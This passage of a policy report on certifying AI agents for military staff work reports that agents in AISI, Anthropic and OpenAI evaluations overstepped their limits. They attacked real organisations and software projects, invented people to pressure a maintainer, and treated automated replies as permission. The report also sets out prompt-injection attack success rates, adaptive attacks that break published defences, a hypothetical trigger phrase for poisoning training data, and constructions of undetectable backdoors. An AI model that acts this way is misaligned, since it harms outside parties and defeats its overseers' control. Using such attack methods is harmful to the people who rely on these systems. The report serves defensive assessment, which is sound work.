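CAISI's early tests are too old to be a guide to current models, but they still offer lessons about testing. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices, banks and travel services from researchers at ETH Zurich. An agent receives an ordinary task and, while doing it, encounters data containing an attack that tries to make it do something harmful. If it completes the harmful task, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that was then among the best at resisting such attacks.

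The strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and AISI then had red-teamers write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, where the attacks succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other simulated settings, so an enemy might not need to know much about the staff assistant's surroundings.

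In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale when they designed attacks to suit each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences tried to keep the model focused on its assigned task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search that adapted its attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people produced 265 successful attacks on one of these two defences and 178 on the other.

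Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. An authorizing official needs to know both, because a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing may still stop a careless opponent, though not a foreign intelligence service. The percentages also come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the twelve defences.

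Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report the results of a large public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, with AISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, where the agents called tools, worked on software or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply, as in the river-crossing example. The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

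| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 (most resistant) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (least resistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success of a set of proven attacks, rerun later | 2.5% | 45% |

The last row comes from a follow-up in which the researchers took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried each of them on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An enemy who can buy access to a well-defended commercial model could therefore develop attacks on it and then try them on a military system that runs a different model.

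A buyer can't infer a model's resistance to hostile instructions from its general ability. Dziemian and colleagues compared the models' attack success rates with their scores on a hard science exam and found only a weak link, which could easily be due to chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparative security tests can help users choose between models.

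Attackers in the contest could see the conversation before their text arrived and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real enemy would have to find out or guess. But each attack had only one turn, so the contest didn't measure what an attacker could do over a long exchange. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in use.

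These models have since been replaced. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is comparing its own products, and an official would want to know the attacks' success rate, who wrote them and how many tries the attackers had.

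### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attempt to hijack the assistant succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. As in the robustness trials, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The table applies the formula to that rate and to the highest and lowest rates from the contest.

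| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A certificate that gives a success rate without a number of attempts is incomplete. The official can estimate that number from the mission. If a headquarters expects to file 1,000 captured documents during a campaign, and wants the chance of any hijacking to stay below 5 per cent even if all of them are hostile, the success rate per document has to be below about 1 in 19,500. Under the zero-failure rule for robustness trials, testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success to support that rate, and the result would hold only for attackers no better than the testers.

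Real attempts are often not independent. When CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent for one try to 80 per cent for 25, whereas the formula with p at 57 per cent gives practically 100 per cent. The average conceals differences between tasks. If four tasks each worked 71 per cent of the time and the fifth never worked, the average would be 57 per cent for one try and would level off at 80 per cent over 25. Testers should therefore apply the formula to each harmful action separately. The official can then also weigh each action separately, which matters because CAISI's list ran from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them.

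An enemy who learns from failure does better than the formula predicts. The 0.5 per cent figure for Claude Opus 4.5 includes every failed first try, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already beaten the Claude and GPT models, at least half of them worked again. An enemy could make hundreds of attempts on a commercial copy of the model, out of the headquarters' sight, and then plant the one document that worked. A certificate should therefore report how long the testers took to find a working attack and, separately, how reliably it works afterwards.

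### Training a model to resist

Developers can reduce p by training a model on examples of attacks and rewarding it for ignoring them. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the difference in resistance between models to the developer and its training methods. In the case of Google's models, 16 per cent of the proven attacks succeeded against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

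But training gives no guarantee against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Nasr and colleagues examined twelve defences, three of which relied on such training, and none of the twelve withstood the adaptive attacks. One of the three was Meta's SecAlign. A model trained with it also took part in the contest, among the open-weight models that Dziemian and colleagues found generally less robust. Any success rate applies only to the version of the model tested, so testers have to measure it again after an update.

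### Limiting what an agent can do

The alternative is to assume that an enemy will sometimes hijack the model and to limit the damage, most simply by removing tools. An assistant that can't send messages can't send the movement orders, although an officer may still forward a misleading summary. Dziemian and colleagues argue that universal attacks make such limits necessary, and recommend designs that keep untrusted text from controlling the agent's actions.

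CaMeL, a design that researchers published in 2025, does this by splitting the agent into parts. In an ordinary agent, the model chooses each action after reading both the user's request u and the documents d, so that

next action = M(u, d),

where M is the model. Hostile text in d can change the action. In CaMeL, one model sees only the request and writes the whole plan in advance:

plan = M(u).

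For the river crossing, this planning model would write a short program to find reports about the crossing, have them summarised, look up the brigade staff's address and send the summary there. A second model, which has no tools, reads the reports and returns the summary as plain data. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, it checks that record against written policies. One policy might allow text from secret reports to go only to people with the right clearance, at addresses taken from the staff directory.

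The enemy's passage now reaches only the model that writes the summary. Even if it takes over that model completely, it can't make the assistant fetch the movement orders, because the program contains no such step. It can't redirect the summary either, because the address comes from the directory. If the software and the policies are correct, text in a document can't add a tool call to the plan or send data where the policies forbid. This guarantee doesn't depend on how well either model resists attacks, so sending more hostile documents doesn't make these actions any more likely.

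Ordinary isolation is less precise than CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for using the design in companies, points out that a hijacked agent can still put secrets into a plausible message if the system permits email. CaMeL checks where the data in each call came from, as well as whether the agent may use email at all.

The guarantee has gaps. The enemy can still make the summary false, and a commander who reads that the crossing is undefended may act on it. If the officer's request leads to a plan with a conditional step, such as alerting the brigade when a report mentions tanks, a hostile report can determine whether that step is taken. The policies may also be too loose. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds the objection that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, a programming language whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

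The design also makes the assistant less useful. If an officer tells it to read the commander's latest message and do what it asks, the planning model can't plan the steps because it can't see the message. An intelligence analyst who follows a name from one report to the next has the same problem, because the next step depends on what each report says. The software can ask a person to approve each new step, but an officer who sees fifty such requests a day may stop reading them. Someone must also write policies for every tool. A headquarters that only summarises its mechanics' maintenance reports would lose little, but one that works through captured papers and requests drone flights would lose more, even though it needs the protection most.

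The design helps assessors because its policies and the software that enforces them are the kind of thing the RMF already examines well. Part of the case for the assistant would then no longer depend on counting failed attacks.

On 1 May, the US civilian cyber agency, CISA (2026), released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. NCSC-NZ, the New Zealand agency, notes that the guide covers risks from an agent's own behaviour. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the guide also recommends building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. By that advice, an agent should handle the maintenance reports well before the captured papers. An official would still have to decide what record on the easier job justifies moving to the harder one.

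### Agents that exceed their authority

Separating instructions from data does not prevent overreach, because the planning model may itself choose a step that nobody authorised. Until July 2026, the evidence for this came mostly from artificial tests. That month, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in by autonomous agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during similar evaluations, after a mistake left an outside firm's test environment connected to the internet.

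Anthropic found two recurring faults in its models. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they would do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to get harmful code onto PyPI, a public site where Python programmers share and download software.

AISI had an incident of its own, described in its *Incident Report* (2026), during 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models on simulated networks. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, in 19 separate ways. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The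 maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Some runs also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. The software developer Simon Willison considered the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. The instructions were also not entirely clear. According to OpenAI, they listed the networks that the agents could attack and several that were off limits, but AISI says it had not specifically told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet for anything but downloads.

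AISI partly addressed these objections in its next experiment, which it reported in September. It tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, again with the cyber classifiers off but this time with a simulated internet, so that no attack could reach a real target. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so vague instructions do not fully explain the behaviour. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and Help Net Security reports that AISI considered this the main limitation of its results.

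OpenAI's own tests found the opposite. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results may be right, because most programming tasks can be finished by permitted means, whereas AISI built its simulations around the kind of situation in which earlier models had gone wrong. An official who saw only one of the results would be misled about which model oversteps more, so overreach tests for the staff assistant should include both ordinary staff work and tasks that it can't complete within its authority.

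How often a model overreaches seems to depend more on its training than on its capability. In July, AISI reported that every model it had examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and suggests that training details explain much of the difference between models. A newer model could therefore overreach more or less often than the one it replaces.

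Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If the staff assistant needs an officer's approval for a risky step, the software should wait for the officer to enter a decision separately, rather than let the model interpret a reply. AISI has drawn similar lessons and now plans to restrict internet access more finely, monitor agents while they run, and assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

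Such barriers have to withstand the model they contain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing. AISI had told the models to attack, so they were acting within their instructions. It had also disabled their safeguards, left the network without human defenders and turned off some Windows protections, and a faulty router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Even so, an assessor who relies on network restrictions to contain the staff assistant should have a model as capable as the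 assistant try to get past them.

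## Establishing where a model came from and whether it was tampered with

Tests for robustness and prompt injection are meant to find unintended weaknesses and are likely to miss a deliberately planted backdoor. Military buyers treat this danger as part of supply-chain security, which combines three questions: whether the file is the one the supplier released, what went into it, and whether somebody deliberately altered its behaviour. Cryptography can answer the first question. Answering the second depends mostly on the supplier's records, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a finished model contains a backdoor.

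### Is this the file the supplier released?

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long with SHA-256, a common choice. Changing just one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different fingerprint. To make another file that matches a given fingerprint, an attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, a number with 78 digits. An attacker who can design both the harmless file and the harmful one needs only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still far beyond any computer.

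The buyer calculates the fingerprint of the delivered file and compares it with the one the supplier published. But an intruder who can replace a model on the supplier's website can often replace the fingerprint beside it too. A digital signature closes this gap. The supplier keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. If m is the model file and H the hash function, the supplier calculates

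s = Sign(private key, H(m)),

and the buyer checks that

Verify(public key, H(m), s) = true.

Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes verification. The buyer therefore knows that the key's holder approved this exact file, as long as nobody has stolen the key and the buyer has the right public key.

Checking a model's signature against the real developer's public key stops a simple form of attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who downloads a popular model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name. The copy will fail this check, but a buyer who checks only that the file has some valid signature will accept it, because the attacker can sign it with their own key.

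Old versions of a model keep their valid signatures, so an attacker could also deliver a genuine release with a known weakness. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a guide the US National Security Agency (NSA) and several allied agencies issued jointly in March 2026, recommends keeping a registry of the exact versions the organisation has tested and approved.

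The signature should cover the weights, the file that defines the model's structure, the software that cuts text into tokens, and the model's standing instructions, because all of them affect its behaviour. To prevent serialization attacks, which hide harmful code in a model file, the joint guide recommends formats that hold only weights. It cites 2025 research in which malicious model files got past the security checks on popular sharing sites.

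### What went into it?

According to the guide, a matching fingerprint or signature shows only that a file is the one its source published. It doesn't reveal changes made before publication, so the buyer also needs to know how the supplier made the model.

For ordinary software, the best evidence is a reproducible build. The buyer builds the product from its source code, following the instructions, and checks that the result has the same fingerprint as the product supplied. The guide recommends this for AI models too, but it will rarely work for a large one. Few buyers could afford to repeat the training. Even training on the same data could produce slightly different weights, and therefore a completely different fingerprint, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The method is more practical for small final steps, such as compressing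 the finished drone classifier to fit the drone's computer.

A signed build record is a cheaper alternative. The system that trains the model records fingerprints of the base model, training data and code, along with the settings. After training, it adds the finished model's fingerprint and signs the whole record. This prevents anyone from later passing off a different dataset as the one used. But the record can be accurate even if the dataset was poisoned, and an intruder who controls the training system can make it sign a false record.

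An AI bill of materials puts such facts into a structured list. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for one, backed by cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries. The elements are voluntary and fall into seven groups, covering the document itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security, and performance. In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the general list for software. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the new list also applies to AI software and to software that customers use as an online service.

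The table shows some of the G7 elements as they might appear for the staff assistant, and how an assessor could check them.

| Element | What the supplier might enter | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | The fingerprint of the weights | Recalculate it from the delivered file |
| Lineage | The open-weight model that the supplier started from | Compare the two sets of weights |
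| Dataset hash | The fingerprint of the training examples | Recalculate it, if the supplier hands over the data |
| Dataset provenance | Who collected, cleaned and labelled the examples | Read the supplier's records and interview the people named |
| Security metrics | The success rate of known attacks | Repeat the tests |

Provenance is the hardest entry to check, and it matters most for poisoning. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) explains that in May 2025 the NSA named the data supply chain as one of three main risks to AI data.

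A bill of materials can also be less complete than it looks. Its author may not be the company that made the model, and the G7 group tells an author who doesn't have the model file to enter the file's fingerprint as unknown. If a contract asks only for a bill of materials, a supplier could satisfy it by delivering one full of unknowns. The military would do better to specify which entries must be filled in and by whom.

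The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that the document does not secure a supply chain by itself, and that organisations have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The document is most useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers discover a backdoor in a widely used base model, a military that has recorded the lineage of its models can find every system built on it within hours, instead of having to ask each supplier.

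### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose a company makes the staff assistant's model by downloading the published weights of an open-weight model and training it further, which is called fine-tuning. The company buys 20,000 example reports with matching summaries from a contractor. One of the contractor's employees works for a foreign intelligence service and plants 300 examples. In each, the report contains the phrase "as of last light" and the summary leaves out enemy air defences.

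The company trains the model, signs it and delivers it with full records. The military then checks everything:

| Check | Result | Why it misses the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the base model | Valid | The base model was clean |
| Fingerprint of the training examples | Matches | The company took it after the employee had planted the 300 |
| Build record | Complete | It correctly lists the poisoned dataset |
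| Signature on the finished model | Valid | The company signed exactly what it had trained |

Nobody at the company has lied, and no intruder has altered the model file. The assistant writes good summaries until an enemy deliberately lets friendly forces capture a report containing the trigger phrase.

Checking the examples themselves would have been more useful. If 1.5 per cent of them are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned example, because 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.95. The company could pay a second contractor to summarise those 200 reports and compare the results. Someone would still have to recognise that a missing sentence about air defences had been left out deliberately.

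### How much poison an attacker needs

Spot checks are far less practical for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from billions of words of mostly public text. Researchers had usually assumed that to tamper with the model, an attacker must control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

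*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

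The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

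A supplier's guarantee that a certain percentage of its training text is trustworthy therefore gives little assurance. If the maker of a model with 13 billion weights guarantees that 99.99 per cent of the text came from trusted sources, the remaining 0.01 per cent is still 26 million tokens, about sixty times as many as the 250 documents contain. If the other training documents were of similar length, an inspector would have to read nearly 1.9 million documents, chosen at random from the whole set, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

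The harm in this experiment was limited, because an assistant that suddenly produces gibberish is a nuisance its users would notice at once. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the models further. They also taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

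Souly and colleagues got a more worrying result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The poisoned model still did about as well on ordinary tests as one trained without the poison. This makes the story of the 300 planted summaries plausible, although the researchers did not try to teach a model to leave out particular facts.

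The study leaves open whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a commercial assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it. They didn't test more complicated behaviour, such as an agent that misuses its tools in one particular situation, and their largest model was small by commercial standards. The study gives an authorizing official reason to ask about training data, but it doesn't prove that 250 web pages could take over the staff assistant.

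### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If checking the data is impractical, the military could examine the finished model instead. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors would defeat any such examination that finishes in a reasonable time. Let f be an honestly trained model and g the same kind of model with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

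|Pr[T flags f] − Pr[T flags g]| ≤ ε,

where ε is a number that quickly becomes negligible as the attacker chooses longer secret keys. In words, the test is almost exactly as likely to flag the honest model as the backdoored one, so its verdict is worthless.

One type of backdoor defeats a tester who can only send inputs to the model and look at the answers. In an image classifier, the last digit of each colour value could carry a short message and a digital signature without visibly changing the picture. If the signature is valid, the backdoored classifier gives whatever answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as a classifier without the backdoor. The attacker has the private key and can add a valid signature to any picture. To find even one picture on which the two classifiers disagree, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof that the tester can't find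 the backdoor therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which the buyer already relies on to check the model file.

An inspector who opens that model might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction that stays hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple type of model with a layer of random numbers that training never changes. A dishonest trainer draws those numbers from a slightly skewed distribution that only the holder of a secret can recognise. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. Cryptographers have good reason to think so, because an efficient solution would also solve problems about high-dimensional grids that no one has solved efficiently despite decades of attempts.

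The result shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but the ones attackers actually plant may still be detectable. The construction that withstands full inspection applies to a much simpler model than the drone classifier or a modern language model. If the buyer supplied the random numbers, a dishonest trainer could not hide a backdoor in them.

The proof also doesn't rule out disabling a backdoor without finding it. Blurring a picture or adding random noise would destroy a signature hidden in the last digits of its pixel values. Paint on a truck couldn't carry such a signature, because the enemy doesn't control the exact values that the drone's camera records. A text document reaches the staff assistant exactly as the enemy wrote it, so such a backdoor would work better against the assistant.

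### What detectors have achieved

TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, was the largest public effort to find backdoors in practice. NIST and its partners trained large sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to tell them apart. NIST ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen.

Two approaches worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but works less well on large models and needs similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour, searching for a small pattern that makes many different inputs produce the same suspicious answer. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful.

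Reese and colleagues score detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

| Models examined | Detector | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Language models with reliable backdoors | Best entries from the top four teams | 1.0 |
| Language models with less reliable backdoors | Worst of the same four | Roughly 0.5 |
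| Models that detect malicious PDF files | Analysis of which inputs matter most | Up to 0.99 |
| Models that detect malicious Android apps | A method that examines the model's gradients | 0.87 overall, 0.62 for the hardest attack |

The fall from 1.0 to guesswork should worry an assessor. In the main test of language models, every backdoor worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The test team then tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the results varied widely. The sample was small, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable backdoors made little difference to the results. But an attacker may accept an unreliable backdoor. If it works on only 30 per cent of the documents that contain the trigger, ten such documents still give the attacker a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

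A detector that scores 1.0 can still raise false alarms. The score means that some threshold would have separated the clean models from the backdoored ones in that test, but an assessor has to choose the threshold before knowing which is which. An authorizing official therefore also needs to know the share of backdoored models that the detector catches and the share of clean models that it flags by mistake.

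When backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones, and that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor. Out of 10,000 models, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms will be real. It will also pass 10 backdoored models as clean.

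False alarms also come from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A model may learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags the model has found a real weakness but no evidence of sabotage. The distinction matters far more to an official deciding whether to accuse the supplier than to one deciding whether to use the model.

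Repairing a flagged model would help, but Reese and colleagues regard the complete removal of backdoors as an unsolved problem. The joint guide suggests pruning, which deletes part of the model but often makes it perform worse. In one TrojAI test on image classifiers, simple pruning still let 24 per cent of attacks succeed and left clean models only 51 per cent accurate. A more elaborate method reduced the attacks' success to 7 per cent and kept clean models 98 per cent accurate, but its designers had trained it on examples of known backdoors, which a real attacker wouldn't supply.

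Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were significantly easier to detect when all the models came from one known base model, because a detector could examine just the changes fine-tuning had made. A supplier that names its base model accurately therefore helps an assessor look for backdoors. This comparison isn't possible for a model trained from scratch, because it has no base model.

TrojAI did not cover language models with more than 7 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues describe today's largest models as an unsolved security problem. They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated red team or a certification body to test AI before using it in critical systems. On present evidence, such a body could certify that named detectors, with stated error rates, had found no backdoor, but not that the model has none.

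### Excluding suppliers by country

When inspection can't show whether a model was tampered with, a government may decide to avoid suppliers it distrusts, as Congress did in section 1532 of the defence act. The mathematics supports such bans, because a company that controls the whole training process is in the best position to plant a backdoor that nobody can find. If a hostile government can compel that company to cooperate, no amount of testing will make its model safe. Excluding the company prevents it from supplying a model with a backdoor or delivering a harmful update later.

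The ban doesn't stop attackers who work through somebody else's product. The agent in the story of the 300 summaries worked for a contractor in a permitted country. Foreign intelligence services can also edit public web pages. Souly and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. An American company may train on that text without dealing with a foreign firm. The joint guide reports that hostile actors are poisoning AI training data, though it does not identify them.

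A model that an American company has fine-tuned from a banned developer's weights may keep a backdoor from the original. An accurate bill of materials would list the original model under lineage. If the supplier hid it, an assessor could compare the weights with those of well-known open models, since a lightly fine-tuned model's weights stay closer to its parent's than a separately trained model's would be. This check fails if the company instead used distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's answers, because the two need not share any weights. The G7 elements therefore count distillation as part of a model's lineage, but the assessor would have to rely on the supplier to disclose it.

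Ownership can also change after a purchase, as the joint guide notes, so a rule about nationality needs much the same records as any other check on the supply chain. Such a rule reduces the number of people with both a motive and an easy opportunity to tamper with a model, but it provides no evidence about any particular model from the remaining suppliers.

### Anthropic and the "supply-chain risk" label

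In 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk, although nobody had shown that its model had been sabotaged. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The dispute became public in February, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security.

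The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a model whose maker decides which military tasks it will perform. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the department feared that the company might add more that would block work the contract allowed. Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated the constitution. It said the government was punishing it for objecting to certain uses of its technology.

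The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which concerns purchases for national security systems. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation". She also found that the government had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

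On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the court read this law broadly, so that a supplier can be a risk if its actions might deny or limit functions the government considers necessary, even without hostile intent. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them.

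Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. The majority said it did not dispute the San Francisco judge's conclusions, since the law before it did not require a bad motive. The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

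The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic had openly described and on what it might do later, not on the discovery of a hidden change. An official who sees the label therefore can't tell whether it refers to a backdoor, a foreign owner or a disagreement about contract terms. These call for different responses. A suspected backdoor is a reason to examine other models with the same parent, but a contract dispute is not.

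Tests can address some of the Pentagon's worry. If the weights are on the military's own servers, a matching fingerprint shows that the supplier has not changed them since the last assessment. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the military can't take the fingerprint and has to trust the supplier's account of which version is running. Testers could also give the model a list of lawful military tasks and count how many it refuses. No test could determine whether a company should be allowed to sell the military a model that refuses some lawful orders.

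## Testing how data and model weights are protected

A matching fingerprint shows that the staff assistant runs the model its supplier released, but it doesn't show where the reports the assistant reads end up. The reports may leak from the software around the model, or from the model itself if someone has trained it on them. The weights also need protection because a thief who copies them can use the model freely and study it for weaknesses.

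### One report's path through the assistant

Suppose the headquarters files a secret report from an informant. The software stores it and adds it to a search index. When an officer asks a related question, the software copies the text into the model's input, and some of it may appear in the answer. The log keeps the input and the answer. A supplier's engineer may see the text while fixing a fault, and somebody may later use the log to train a new model.

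| Point | Possible leak | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A backup or the search index keeps a copy with weaker access rules | Delete a marked report, then look for it in every copy |
| Retrieval | The search tool returns the report to an officer without clearance for it | Ask the same question from accounts with different clearances |
| Prompt | Text from one officer's session enters another's | Run sessions side by side, each with its own marker |
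| Output | The assistant puts the secret in a message to the wrong person | Request messages to people with different clearances and inspect what the software sends |
| Log | Administrators without clearance can read the conversation | Search the logs for the marker and check who can open them |
| Supplier support | A fault report carries the text to the supplier | Cause a crash during work on a marked report and inspect everything that leaves |
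| Training | A later model learns the report | Search the training files for the marker, then test the model for memorisation |

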